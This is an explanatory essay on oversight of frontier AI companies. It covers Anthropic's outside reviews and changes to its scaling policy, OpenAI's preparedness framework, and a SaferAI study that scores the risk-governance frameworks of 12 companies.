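The internal audit profession's rules require audit teams to have a programme for assessing and improving the quality of their work. The IIA's *Internal Audit Quality Assurance and Improvement* reports that only 34 per cent of heads of audit in a 2015 survey said they fully met this requirement. Many of the others did not tell their boards about the shortfall. Heads of audit who did meet the requirement were more likely to report to a board or audit committee, although this does not show which came first.

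An outside check can cover either procedure or substance. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but this review does not assess whether the resulting decisions were safe. An earlier internal review shows why the difference matters. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts.

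Anyone could have found the first fault by checking the dates, but only someone who understood the tests would have noticed the second, which was potentially much more serious. Anthropic judged that both posed minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in its testing and extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic's newer outside reviews can examine the substance of its risk reports. Reviewers receive a report with almost nothing removed, assess its reasoning, and publish their disagreements within about 30 days. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. These rules address part of the problem in Gujarat, where polluting plants could choose a lenient auditor. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose income depends entirely on AI companies.

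But unless the trust requests such a review, Anthropic has to arrange one only if the model is capable enough to replace the company's research staff or help double the pace of AI progress, and the public version of the report also leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is that capable, so the trust's power to request a review at any time is an important safeguard, provided the trustees know when to use it.

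OpenAI has reduced its commitment to outside checks. According to the commentary *OpenAI preparedness framework*, the company promised in its 2023 framework that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results. In the 2025 version, it promises outside tests of a model's capabilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such tests are "available and feasible". That wording is more realistic about the shortage of good testers, but it lets the company decide when it needs checking. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it "may" seek outside advice and promises to assess that framework at least once a year, in a process its legal department helps to run.

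### How the published frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion.

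| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who checks both. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow good governance from older industries, whereas researchers are still developing ways to analyse the risks of AI. The low governance scores are therefore harder to excuse, because a company can appoint a risk officer or let auditors speak to the board without a scientific breakthrough.

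The median score was nevertheless 0 per cent for having an executive risk officer and 0 per cent for internal audit. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Cohere, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause, and did not make clear who could veto a release.

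These scores are based on documents rather than conduct, so a company can gain points for a promise it never keeps. The researchers also mainly assessed whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A low score is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot hold a company to account than that its safety staff are powerless.

Companies have changed their frameworks since then, not always in the same direction. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which had been in its policy from the start, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced it with plans for its own conduct and recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from inside the company, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. The old promise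 was therefore weaker than it looked, but staff who objected to a release could at least appeal to it.

Two months later, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic therefore reduced its obligations to act on a danger but improved the checks on whether it describes that danger honestly. A reviewer can now publicly criticise a poor argument for going ahead, but cannot point to a firm rule requiring Anthropic to stop.

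OpenAI has been slower to change its main framework. In April 2025 it said it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical under the existing version. The 2025 statement was not a binding promise, and OpenAI had by then tightened its security and monitoring in practice. But the rules on who advises, who decides and who can be ignored were the same as before its models became so dangerous.

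Later that month, OpenAI proposed a stricter standard for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it, ideally with a safety case, which is a structured argument about the risks, backed by evidence. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn this into a rule. To make the rule effective, it will have to decide who can reject a safety case and whether the people who want the training run can overrule a rejection.
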